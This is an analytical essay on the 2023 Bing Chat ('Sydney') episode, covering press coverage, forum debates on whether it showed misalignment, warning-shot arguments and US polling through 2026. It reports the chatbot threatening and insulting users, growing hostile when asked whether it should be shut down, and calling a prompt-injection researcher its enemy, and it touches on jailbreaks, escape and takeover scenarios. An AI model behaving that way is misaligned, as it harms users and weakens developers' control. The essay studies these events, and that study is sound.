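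*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most-visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation they described. For example, it would tag a sentence about artists warning against AI images as a warning, with the artists as the speaker. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. The number of such articles rose from about 300 to about 2,260, mainly because monthly coverage of AI grew from 132 articles to 842.

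Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the shares at 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific misuses, such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% of the later sentences by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's. A story like TIME's might count as an unspecified threat, but so might a vague remark that AI is risky. The sample also leaves out the New York Times and the Washington Post, because both charge for access.

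Other studies do not fill the gap. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) summarises earlier work on coverage from 2010 to 2022, in which 47% of articles about AI explicitly addressed risks. The four risk categories were cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and biased data. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which followed coverage up to November 2023, found it optimistic overall and more reserved about regulation and security. That seems to contradict Roe and Perkins, but they studied only British headlines, and headlines tend to be gloomier than the articles. Horvathova complained in a 2024 master's dissertation that research on AI in the media had not examined existential risk specifically. Ryazanov and colleagues list loss of control among the fears that researchers found in coverage before ChatGPT, so it is possible to count how often it appears.

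Neither study of early 2023 reports what share of coverage explained the failures as a loss of control. A major magazine gave that explanation within about ten days of Bing's launch, and at least one leading newspaper mentioned it in passing. It was probably much less common than complaints about Microsoft's haste, but that is an impression from a couple of dozen prominent pieces.

### Role play, leading questions and responsibility

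Critics attacked the coverage almost as soon as it appeared. After the Washington Post published an interview with the chatbot, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked journalists on Twitter to "please stop anthropomorphizing these systems", according to VentureBeat's *No, I didn't test the new Bing AI chatbot last week*. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) argued that people who exaggerate what AI can do and people who spread false fears about it were helping each other. Columbia Journalism Review listed "I Want to Be Alive" among alarmist headlines.

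Critics mainly charged that reporters had mistaken role play for confession. Roose's transcript partly supports this. Before the chatbot listed its dark wishes, it wrote, "Please remember that this is not the real me. This is just an experiment." Roose left that out of his column, but he kept the "if" in what the chatbot wrote about a shadow self, and the Times published the whole transcript. During the conversation, he had also praised the chatbot for being honest about its feelings and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer.

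The Washington Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it ‘can feel or think things’* (2023) quotes the chatbot in its title, but the reporter, Hamza Shaban, used the phrase first. He wrote, "I didn't know you could feel or think things? Can you?" and the chatbot answered, "Of course I can feel or think things." The newspaper chose this reply for its headline even though its introduction warned that treating the chatbot as human would bring humanlike replies.

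Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database (2023) compared chatbots with improvising comedians, who accept whatever their partner proposes and add to it, in a post on its blog, *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. Roose proposed a shadow self, so the chatbot invented one. McGregor also showed that a strong pattern can override an instruction. He told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits" and then typed "Shave and a haircut", and ChatGPT immediately replied with the forbidden words.

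He claimed that the hidden instructions, the earlier messages or the statistics of online speech could explain every reply in Roose's transcript. The claim is hard to fault because the statistics of online speech can explain almost any sentence after the fact. The explanation fits the shadow self well and the love story less well. When Roose asked which programming languages the chatbot knew, it began with Python and ended by declaring its love again. An improviser who followed the rule would have accepted the new subject, but the chatbot was building on its own earlier lines.

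Role play is also a poor excuse for Microsoft. One of the hidden instructions that McGregor reprinted covered users who try to manipulate the chatbot by "testing, acting" and similar tricks. Microsoft had foreseen the problem and told the chatbot how to respond, but the instruction did not work.

Critics and Microsoft agreed that long or leading conversations had produced the chatbot's dramatic replies, and Microsoft had placed the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. The Post interview fits this closely. The chatbot was courteous for thirteen messages and refused a request to talk as if it had no rules. Its replies turned resentful when Shaban asked about Roose. In his sixteenth message, Shaban revealed that he was a journalist and asked how that made the chatbot feel, and it called itself "betrayed and angry".

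The Associated Press found otherwise. The chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, although the worst insults came later in a long exchange. According to Allyn, they started when O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut it down. The question was provocative, but a search engine should be able to handle it. Long conversations were also not that rare. Microsoft told the Post that 90% of them had fewer than 15 messages, but if a million testers had held just one conversation each, up to 100,000 conversations would have had 15 or more.

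The charge that talk of the chatbot's feelings hid corporate responsibility is true of some passages and headlines. McGregor thought the greatest danger was "treating the chatbot as having moral weight" and holding it responsible for its own actions. When Microsoft did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the chatbot's behaviour, the agency printed the chatbot's comments instead, including a request not to "cherry-pick the negative examples". But the same article also reported Microsoft's promises and Narayanan's criticism of the company. Nearly every long piece about Sydney named Microsoft as responsible.

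McGregor's own organisation had the same habit. The database's editors filed the Post interview under the title "Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users", and the threats that TIME reported under "Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users". Both titles describe the chatbot as acting and mention no company. "Hallucinated" is also an odd word here, because people in the field use it for invented facts. It fits a chatbot's claim to have feelings, but not an insult. Using it for Sydney's hostility groups that hostility with factual errors such as a wrong earnings figure, which Microsoft had already told everyone to expect.

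The VentureBeat reporter who reported Mitchell's complaint thought Mitchell expected too much of people. The chatbot had a name, called itself "I" and ended its replies with emoji, and the reporter caught herself saying "Poor Bing!" to her husband although she knew better. Microsoft had chosen much of that manner. Early in its conversation with Roose, the chatbot repeated its instruction to be "entertaining, and engaging", but he did not mention this in his column.

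## 2023: the dispute over whether Bing Chat was a warning about AI risk

On 15 February 2023, the day before Roose's column appeared, Evan Hubinger collected Bing Chat's strangest replies in his LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, which he gradually expanded to eleven examples. He accepted only examples with screenshots and could not be certain all were real, but he thought a person would struggle to fake the chatbot's peculiar way of repeating itself.

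The list began with the threat to von Hagen and the quarrel over *Avatar*. The chatbot also told a user that it didn't care whether they were dead or alive. It described an article about its weakness to prompt injection (an attack that inserts new instructions into the text a chatbot reads) as a hoax, and then called the attack's author its enemy. It insisted that it remembered a user named Adam and made up summaries of their conversations on dates before he could have used it. When another user asked it to translate a post about Sydney, after cutting the part that mentioned the chatbot, it found the original online and refused.

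Zvi Mowshowitz went through the entries one by one in his roundup *AI #1* and thought some weaker than others. In one, the user had claimed to have superpowers and been fairly hostile, so the chatbot had some grounds for calling the user a liar. He also advised readers not to take a system's account of its feelings too seriously if they had asked for one.

### What counted as misalignment

Hubinger's test was whether the model had done things that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted the test in the comments but doubted that Hubinger had used it to choose his examples. If he had, Wentworth argued, most of them would have been invented sources, which were surely much more common than threats. Wentworth also thought invented facts were the more serious failure for Microsoft, since someone might believe one, lose money and sue.

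Other participants replied that threatening customers was new and obviously bad for the company. ChatGPT also made up sources, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anyone.

Bing Chat clearly failed this test, but so would a search engine that crashed regularly, so "misaligned" means less here than the post's title suggests. The important part of Hubinger's case was the comparison with ChatGPT. Bing Chat was newer and apparently more capable, yet it behaved worse, and nobody outside the companies knew why.

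### Threats and plans

Wentworth's main objection was that a language model's sentences need not describe anything going on inside it. A model could write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without any part of its computation representing the person or the killing. He thought the evidence to look for was text that caused someone's death, or that the model had shaped to do so.

One commenter replied that people who are not trying to kill you very rarely say that they are, so the sentence must be evidence of something. Another pointed out that actors playing villains often say it.

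Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 people who mean to kill someone tells the victim so, and that one in 100,000 people with no such intention says the same thing. Hearing the threat from a person then multiplies the odds of a real plan by 1,000. But a model that learned from fiction and forum quarrels might write a threat in one out of ten heated arguments without any plan. Even if a model with a plan always announced it, the threat would multiply the odds by only ten. If such a model announced its plan one time in 100, the threat would be evidence against a plan. Wentworth's conclusion therefore looks right for Bing Chat, but it depends on how often models write empty threats, which outsiders could not measure.

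Another writer, in a more careful reply, agreed with most of this. They would have bet fairly strongly against Bing's threats reflecting any intention, but they knew of no principled way to tell a "hallucinated" threat from one produced by something like planning, and did not believe anyone else did. On that view, Wentworth was overconfident in writing that the threats did not imply such a plan "at all".

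One forum member proposed an experiment in which a user would tell the chatbot that reading the name of the lead actor in *Transformers* would cause them to kill themselves, then provoke it by discussing prompt injection. If the chatbot wrote the name, its hostility would amount to more than tone. Another member tried roughly this in about five conversations. The chatbot usually became annoyed and sometimes angry, and it ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. The result is consistent with Wentworth's view that the anger was only text, but five conversations cannot establish much, and the chatbot might have withheld the name because it was following an instruction.

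The best reply to Wentworth was that a model playing a murderous character convincingly enough may be as dangerous to its victim as one that wants to kill. One commenter imagined a future model, which they called GPT-6, that could send requests to any website. If it wrote, "I'm thinking about ways to kill you," it would choose its next action as a continuation of a text containing that sentence, and the action might fit the sentence.

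Another participant gave the example of SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a task into steps for a robot to carry out. In a descendant of such a system, the robot could act on a violent line in the written plan. The participant admitted that such a plot would be easy to catch, because a second model could check the plans for anything bad. But running it would roughly double the computing cost, so a company might not bother.

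This reply applies to later systems, since Bing Chat had no means of carrying out its threats. But chatbots that could take actions were not far off. In a different thread that month, a commenter predicted that someone would soon turn a chatbot into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answer, and reporting back the result. The commenter later added a note citing Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, two programs that did this.

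### Did the users provoke it?

One forum member found most reports of chatbot misbehaviour "extraordinarily cheesy", because somebody had usually worked hard to get the bad answer. The member argued that people do not expect other tools, or other humans, to resist that kind of misuse. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, similarly held that a model which a user turns against its creator's wishes is no more misaligned than image software that someone uses to make fake pornography. Others answered that the company had trained the model to refuse, so a model that complied was misaligned with the company even if it pleased the user.

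That dispute is mostly about DAN. The member who complained of cheesy examples thought Bing was "a little more concerning", since it seemed to turn on people by accident. Someone replied that this often happened when the user was not trying to coax it. Many of the screenshots did show users needling the chatbot, for instance by calling it "kiddo" or having it look up a person who had written about attacking it, but these users had not told it to be hostile. The person who replied also said that none of the prompts would have produced anything remotely similar from ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and that those two turned malicious only when someone asked them to play an evil character or did something equivalent.

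The user who had called Bing "kiddo" then explained in the thread that they had meant the word kindly. Another user, after only about four conversations with Bing, had received a defensive and suspicious reply to an innocent question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters).

Another user, who had spent a week using the chatbot as Microsoft intended, reported that it became defensive only once. The user thought most of the prompts in Hubinger's list would also upset a person, and that Bing behaved like a fairly normal but insecure human.

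The comparison with ChatGPT is a good answer to the claim that users provoked Bing Chat's hostile replies. If similar prompts get calm replies from one chatbot and furious replies from the other, the prompts alone cannot explain the fury. But the comparison relied on people's impressions of the products, and it does not identify what Microsoft did differently. It also does not answer the claim in every case, since Roose's questions about a shadow self did amount to asking for a dark character.

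### Karnofsky's "yes and no"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written a long series of essays on how AI might cause a global catastrophe. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky (2023) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Bing Chat's behaviour showed the first signs of the dangers he had described. He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles.

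He began with the reasons for "no". He was most concerned about AI that develops aims of its own because its developers train it by ambitious trial and error, and he did not think Bing Chat's training had left much room for that. He thought it was more likely to be "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", although he added that this could be dangerous too. He accepted Branwen's guess that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, and thought the problem might be simple to fix. He also saw no risk that Bing Chat itself would cause a catastrophe.

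The "yes" was about the developers. A company spends a great deal of money training a model to predict text, and gets some kind of AI. People then have to speculate about why it is polite or hostile, or good or bad at mathematics. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote. He found it disturbing that Bing Chat's behaviour had no clear explanation, and he expected companies to build much more powerful systems in the same way and rush them to customers.

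Part of that mystery came from secrecy, since Microsoft knew how it had trained the model and could have tested some of the rival theories. Karnofsky's case would have been stronger if he had distinguished secrecy from ignorance. But secrecy does not explain why Microsoft was surprised. Its staff knew the training history and had tested the model at length, yet did not foresee how it would treat a user who wanted to see a film.

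Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to become less weird, since changing an AI's behaviour is straightforward. He warned that this "might not be enough, and might even provide false reassurance". On this view, Sydney would alert people for a few weeks, and then the fix would create an illusion of control by leaving them more confident than they should be.

### The fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky had argued that no event would settle the matter for the public. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people are reluctant to look foolish and take other people's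 calm as a sign that reacting would be foolish.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because, when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. Most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He argued that advanced AI would have no equivalent, and that concern about it would stay embarrassing until very late. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quoted his conclusion that people who won't act under those conditions will, at best, act when it is "too late to help much".

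Grace (2021), who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, disputed this. She thought people seldom wait for a single signal. Instead, evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and some brave people raise the problem early despite the embarrassment. If so, the lack of an alarm matters much less.

Soon after the first hostile transcripts appeared, a LessWrong user argued in *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* that the chatbot was a warning about AI risk. The user thought it was far more intelligent than ChatGPT and probably ran on GPT-4, and that its childish, emotional character would be an excellent disguise for a manipulator. The user also took Microsoft's cap on session length as a sign that the company had no better way to control the chatbot, but called all this mostly speculative.

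One commenter said that Bing was scary, but "in expected ways". The commenter argued that anyone who had seen people break ChatGPT should already have known that these companies were careless, and added that GPT-3 could play equally nasty characters. This commenter also doubted that raising an alarm would work, because nobody could clearly show an outsider why Bing Chat implied a risk to human survival. Another answered that the alarm had been ringing for years and that Bing was when "a whole bunch of people finally heard it". The first commenter replied that people alerted this way might try to fix the wrong problem.

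Some comments in the same thread supported that worry. A newcomer with some background in machine learning was 99% sure that a language model could never be worrying, since it only predicts the next word. After several long replies, the newcomer found the arguments about future systems more convincing than the post itself, but still thought people were worried about Bing because they had mistaken it for a person. A self-described layman, by contrast, had already moved their expectation of transformative AI from about 2050 to within the decade because of ChatGPT, and moved it to within five years because of Sydney. The layman had been sure that Microsoft would take Bing down within 24 hours of the threat to von Hagen, and could not understand why it hadn't.

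The post's opening shows that Bing Chat was not a fire alarm by Yudkowsky's definition. Its author volunteered to be "one of those weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm", hoping to make panic respectable, which a real fire alarm would have made unnecessary. The post fits Grace's account much better, as do some of the episode's smaller effects. For example, a reader of *AI #1* wrote that the Bing episode had prompted them to look deeper into AI safety, but added that they would probably have done so anyway.

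The essay *I am Bing, and I am evil*, on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, made a similar argument to the LessWrong post for a wider audience. It conceded that Sydney was not coherent or intelligent enough to be a threat, but asked readers to imagine a "Sydney 5.0" that escaped and copied itself a million times.

Even sympathetic observers were uncertain about Bing Chat's value as a warning in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* One contributor called the chatbot "a great educational lesson", because it threatened and tried to seduce people but could not do anything to them. Another suggested that people might draw the wrong lesson, remembering Bing Chat as a misaligned AI that somebody had shut down, and so "nothing to worry about".

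### Branwen's objection to warning shots

By August 2024 Sydney had become a joke and had gained fans. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY", and people were setting its lines to music. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Branwen argued that this showed there would be no warning shots of the kind people hoped for, because "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

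He argued that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, so observers can always conclude that the danger was exaggerated. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire and kill someone, people call it a shooting instead. He said a model's first attempts at deceit would look incompetent, even adorable, like a small child's threat to kill its parents. Parakhin's team had treated Sydney as a bug to patch, and after enough patches people had grown used to it. In his view, people who say they will worry about AI when there is a warning shot haven't specified what evidence would convince them.

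For example, one reader had already commented under Hubinger's post that the threats and insults made Bing "sound fun to talk with," and had joined the waiting list.

Branwen is right that nobody can identify a warning shot by looking at the event alone. He later illustrated this with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody but caused an enormous backlash, while several worse accidents are almost forgotten. But a term defined by its effects can still be useful. For example, a bestseller is defined by its sales, and it still makes sense to ask what helps a book become one.

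Some writers have tried to specify in advance how large an effect a warning shot must have. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, sets the threshold at an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Bing Chat did not come near that. The post also cites a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics would have been moved most by an evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that would only have raised their estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1% to 1%. Bing Chat's rudeness is unlikely to have moved them more. The definition in the EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry is stricter in another way because it requires a global catastrophe, so under it Bing Chat could at most be a "warning sign".

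Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an international pause on AI development, argued in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that a warning shot changes minds only if people already have a picture of the world in which it means something. ChatGPT had been such an event for her. As a contrasting example, she imagined an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has moved on.

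One commenter disagreed with the emphasis on public opinion, arguing that accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them in detail, as investigators do after a plane crash. Bing Chat was poorly suited to such study because outsiders could examine its messages but not the model, and Microsoft published no investigation. In its account of the first week, Microsoft discussed users' wish for live sports scores and said that long sessions could produce an unintended tone.

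### If Sydney had no feedback training

If Microsoft left out feedback training, Hubinger's "scary hypothesis", that such behaviour might be harder to train out of larger models, would lose most of its support. His simpler claim would still hold, because Microsoft did not want a chatbot that threatened people, however it was trained. Wentworth's objection would be stronger, since a model closer to a base model is more likely to be continuing a quarrel like those in its training data. The comparison with ChatGPT would still show that users were not to blame, but it would also be mildly reassuring, because ChatGPT had the extra training and stayed calm.

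One forum member found Branwen's theory reassuring because it meant RLHF was not to blame for Sydney. Branwen agreed, but said the jailbreaks of ChatGPT had already shown what was wrong with RLHF. This reminded him of *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, a 1996 article on how an attacker can take over a program by giving it more input than it has room for. Programmers patched each hole as it turned up but kept using the languages that allowed them, and attackers were still finding new holes 27 years later.

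The missing training doesn't weaken Karnofsky's argument, since he had assumed from the start that it was missing. It even strengthens his warning about false reassurance. If a known technique can remove the hostility in a few weeks, the public will stop seeing the symptom while the company understands its model no better than before.

The argument about the companies is strongest in this case, because Microsoft would have released the chatbot without using a remedy that already existed. One participant in Hubinger's thread thought the episode could serve as a warning shot about the internal practices that leave an organisation badly mistaken about the safety of its own product. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, Siebe Rozendal worried about what he called secondary releases. He thought that even if the first company is careful, a rival may release a much worse model just to have a chance,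 and the first may then feel it has to move faster.

One defender of Microsoft wrote that Bing Chat was "ready for release" in the sense that most software is, and another wrote that companies run limited tests to find such problems. The second argument is weaker because Microsoft had already received a complaint from India and a warning from OpenAI.

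## 2023 to 2026: what the public and lawmakers concluded

The forum writers who called Bing Chat a warning were guessing at its effect on everyone else. Part of that guess can be checked, because pollsters found that Americans became considerably more worried about AI between shortly before the episode and the following summer. It is much harder to show that Sydney or DAN caused much of the increase, or that the worry was about control.

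### Concern before and after February 2023

Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, regularly asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Dates of the poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
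| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was slightly different because it began by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. The wording has not changed since December 2022, so it does not explain the jump in 2023.

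The December 2022 poll was well timed to serve as a baseline. It opened twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first DAN instructions appeared on Reddit on the poll's fourth day. Almost nobody who answered can have heard of DAN, and only testers and a few readers of a Microsoft support forum had encountered Sydney. By the next poll, more than five months after Bing Chat's outbursts, the share of people who were mainly concerned had risen by 14 points, while the middle group had shrunk by 10 points and the excited group by 5.

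The 2026 poll questioned 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about 2.5 points. A rise of 14 points far exceeds that margin, but every change since 2023 falls within it. Pew Research Center described Americans in August 2026 as "increasingly wary of AI", which is true compared with 2021 or 2022 but not with 2023. Young adults' concern has kept rising since 2023 while the national figure has stayed flat, so concern has presumably fallen slightly in some older group.

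The other repeated survey is Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run since 2021. It surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in the spring of 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 answers and combined scores from the two years and found statistically significant changes in nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about five of the 93 would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

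One of the nine was a rise in how threatening people found AI. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which reports the same survey in more detail, the share who agreed that AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% in 2021 to 58.7% in 2023. Given the sample sizes, the true rise was probably between 4 and 12 points. Respondents also reported coming across more stories about AI, as one would expect after press coverage had grown severalfold.

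Pauketat and colleagues described public opinion in 2023 as "largely consistent" with opinion in 2021, which qualifies the Pew figures. Americans felt more threatened, but any change in most of their beliefs about AI was too small for a survey of 1,200 people to detect. However, most of the AIMS questions concern the moral standing of machines, and DAN would probably not have changed people's views on that.

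### What else happened that spring

Sydney was one of many AI stories between the two Pew polls. In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, mentioned several of the others in his testimony to the US Senate (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months |
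| 5 April | Newspapers reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor |
| 1 May | The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about AI |
| From May | American screenwriters went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI in writing scripts |
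| 16 May | Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, whose chair opened with a fake recording of his own voice |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, signed by leading researchers and company heads |
| June | A court fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House |

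Any of these could have made people more concerned, as could simply trying ChatGPT and wondering what it meant for one's job. Opinion polls give only the total:

change in concern = effect of Sydney and DAN + effect of everything else

The polls give no way to divide the 14 points between the two terms. The AIMS figures are even less help because the earlier survey dates from 2021, so the interval includes all of 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made headlines by suggesting that one of the company's chatbots was self-aware.

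Sydney could account for the whole 14-point rise only if a large share of the people who heard about it became mainly concerned. Suppose a quarter of American adults heard about it. Concern within that quarter would have had to rise by 56 points. But 38% of adults were already mainly concerned in December 2022, so at most 62% could have changed in that direction, and about nine in ten of them (56/62) would have had to do so. If one in ten did, Sydney contributed about 1.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise in these polls. If half of adults heard about it, 45% of those who could change would still have had to.

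Sydney may also have influenced the public indirectly, since some of the researchers and journalists who spoke up that spring had presumably read the transcripts. Opinion polls could not trace this influence to Sydney, because the public would have heard from the researchers and journalists instead.

Randomised experiments are the usual way round this problem. Researchers could show half the participants the *Avatar* quarrel and the other half an ordinary chatbot conversation, then ask everyone how far the developers had the system under control. Because participants are assigned at random, any large difference must come from the reading. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,600 people in each half. The experiment would still measure opinions only a few minutes after reading, whereas the illusion-of-control claim depends on whether people held those opinions months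 later, after Microsoft had made Bing Chat civil again and they had got used to asking it everyday questions.

### Worried about what?

People can worry about AI without thinking it is hard to control. An accountant may expect to lose her job to AI precisely because she thinks it will do what its makers designed it to do.

Jobs seem to explain much of the concern. Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans in August 2024 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 71% expected it in June 2026. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. The wording of Pew's question on excitement and concern is limited to AI "in daily life", so the results don't separate people worried about jobs from people alarmed by Roose's column.

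The Sentience Institute asked about control more directly in a supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 adults in June and July 2023, four months after Sydney. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. In the same period, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one respondent in twenty agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people could control an AI and use it to kill everyone. But much of the overlap more likely comes from people who tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, especially on a subject they have seldom thought about. If so, both figures are too high, and neither is very reliable.

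In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 27% of Americans trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits. About half thought AI development was moving too fast, and 71% supported regulation to slow it down.

Most Americans seem to have thought that people could control powerful AI, but only about a quarter trusted the people building it to do so. Readers would have gotten roughly the same view from most coverage of Bing Chat, which blamed Microsoft for rushing and seldom suggested that nobody knew how to do better. But the coverage may not have shaped public opinion, because Americans already had plenty of reasons to distrust technology companies.

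The 27% figure is the most relevant to the illusion-of-control claim, whose weakest step was that people who meet a polite chatbot infer that its developers have it under control. By the summer of 2023, most Americans would not say they believed developers had this control, although ChatGPT had been polite to its users for more than half a year. But without a matching figure from January 2023, it is impossible to tell whether the public failures destroyed the belief or whether it was never widespread. The critics and those who answered them both assumed there had been an illusion to dispel, but the polls give that assumption little support.

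Some people concluded that chatbots might be sentient, a conclusion that worried McGregor and the other critics of the press. In the 2023 surveys, 10% of respondents said that ChatGPT was sentient and 37% were not sure. The question was about ChatGPT, which had behaved better than Bing Chat, and again there is no earlier figure for comparison.

### More users, no less concern

Meanwhile, Americans have used chatbots more and more. The Next Web (2026), reporting Pew's findings that June, quoted Pew researcher Jeffrey Gottfried as saying that Americans are bringing AI into their homes but are "still highly skeptical of it" and of its effect on society.

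Public concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, although chatbots have on the whole become more polite since February 2023 and far more people talk to them. These figures don't support the claim that growing use means people have stopped worrying. They also don't support a strong version of the illusion-of-control claim, under which politer chatbots should have reassured the public and gradually reduced concern.

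The evidence is weaker than it looks. Worry about jobs rose by 7 points in the last two of those years, which could have hidden a fall in worry about something else. Later failures, some of them much more harmful than Bing Chat's, may also have cancelled out some reassurance. And the claim could still be true of the people who matter most to its proponents, such as engineers, investors and regulators, whom a national poll barely samples.

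People who know chatbots well may be less worried about AI. For the third AIMS survey, in late 2024, the Sentience Institute recruited one sample from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and another through the polling firm Ipsos. The Prolific respondents had more experience of AI and saw less risk in it, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. Using AI may make people less worried, or people who like AI may both use it more and sign up for online studies. Either way, a difference between polls run by different firms in different years may reflect who was sampled rather than a change in opinion.

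Experts are also much more optimistic about AI than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web cites, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts presumably knew more about jailbreaks and hostile chatbots, so knowing how easily a chatbot's politeness breaks down evidently need not make a person pessimistic about AI as a whole.

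The Pew question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, since someone slightly more concerned than excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. When pollsters asked American adults in early 2025 how much they worried, a majority still said only a little or not at all. Worry had grown modestly since 2023.

### Two sceptics who moved

Most of the evidence that Bing Chat changed minds concerns individuals. Seth Herd's post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, which counts Gary Marcus and Russ Roberts among those who changed their minds, opens by looking forward to the next public AI scare.

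Marcus explained his change on another podcast, with Sam Harris and Stuart Russell. He still doubted that language models had real intelligence, but he worried about the companies' haste, which had also pushed Google into a rushed release. He had changed his mind about companies, which is compatible with thinking that a slower one would have kept its chatbot under control. He had complained for years that language models were unreliable, so he hardly needed Bing Chat to persuade him of that.

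Roberts went further. Herd thought Roberts had been highly sceptical of the danger in earlier interviews and now seemed "pretty much won over". But Roberts was interviewing Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective and had recently published the essay that asked readers to imagine a "Sydney 5.0". Hoel was persuasive and spent an hour or so explaining what the transcripts meant. This fits Elmore's view that a warning works only on people who have some picture of the world in which it matters, since Hoel gave Roberts that picture.

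Two converts would prove little even if both had named Sydney as the reason. Suppose there were 50 well-known sceptics, and one in twenty became noticeably more worried in any few months for unrelated reasons. There would then have been two or three converts in the spring of 2023 even without a scare. Herd would also have been less likely to notice a sceptic who became more sceptical after reading the transcripts.

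He found it easy to persuade laypeople that AI might be an existential danger, and very hard to persuade experts. One friend, who had worked at DeepMind, thought that advanced AI was 30 years away or might never arrive, so there was no point in discussing its risks yet. Bing Chat could change such a person's mind only by making advanced AI seem closer, which would be a reaction to the model's abilities more than to whether anyone controlled it.

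Herd's larger fear was that the public would split along party lines, as Americans had over climate change even as the scientific evidence grew stronger. There is now a partisan gap, but it is over trust in the United States to regulate AI. The Next Web cites a March 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to do so, probably mostly because Donald Trump had returned to office two months earlier.

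### Sydney in the Senate

The clearest official use of the episode was Russell's testimony on 25 July 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian researcher who had helped invent modern neural networks.

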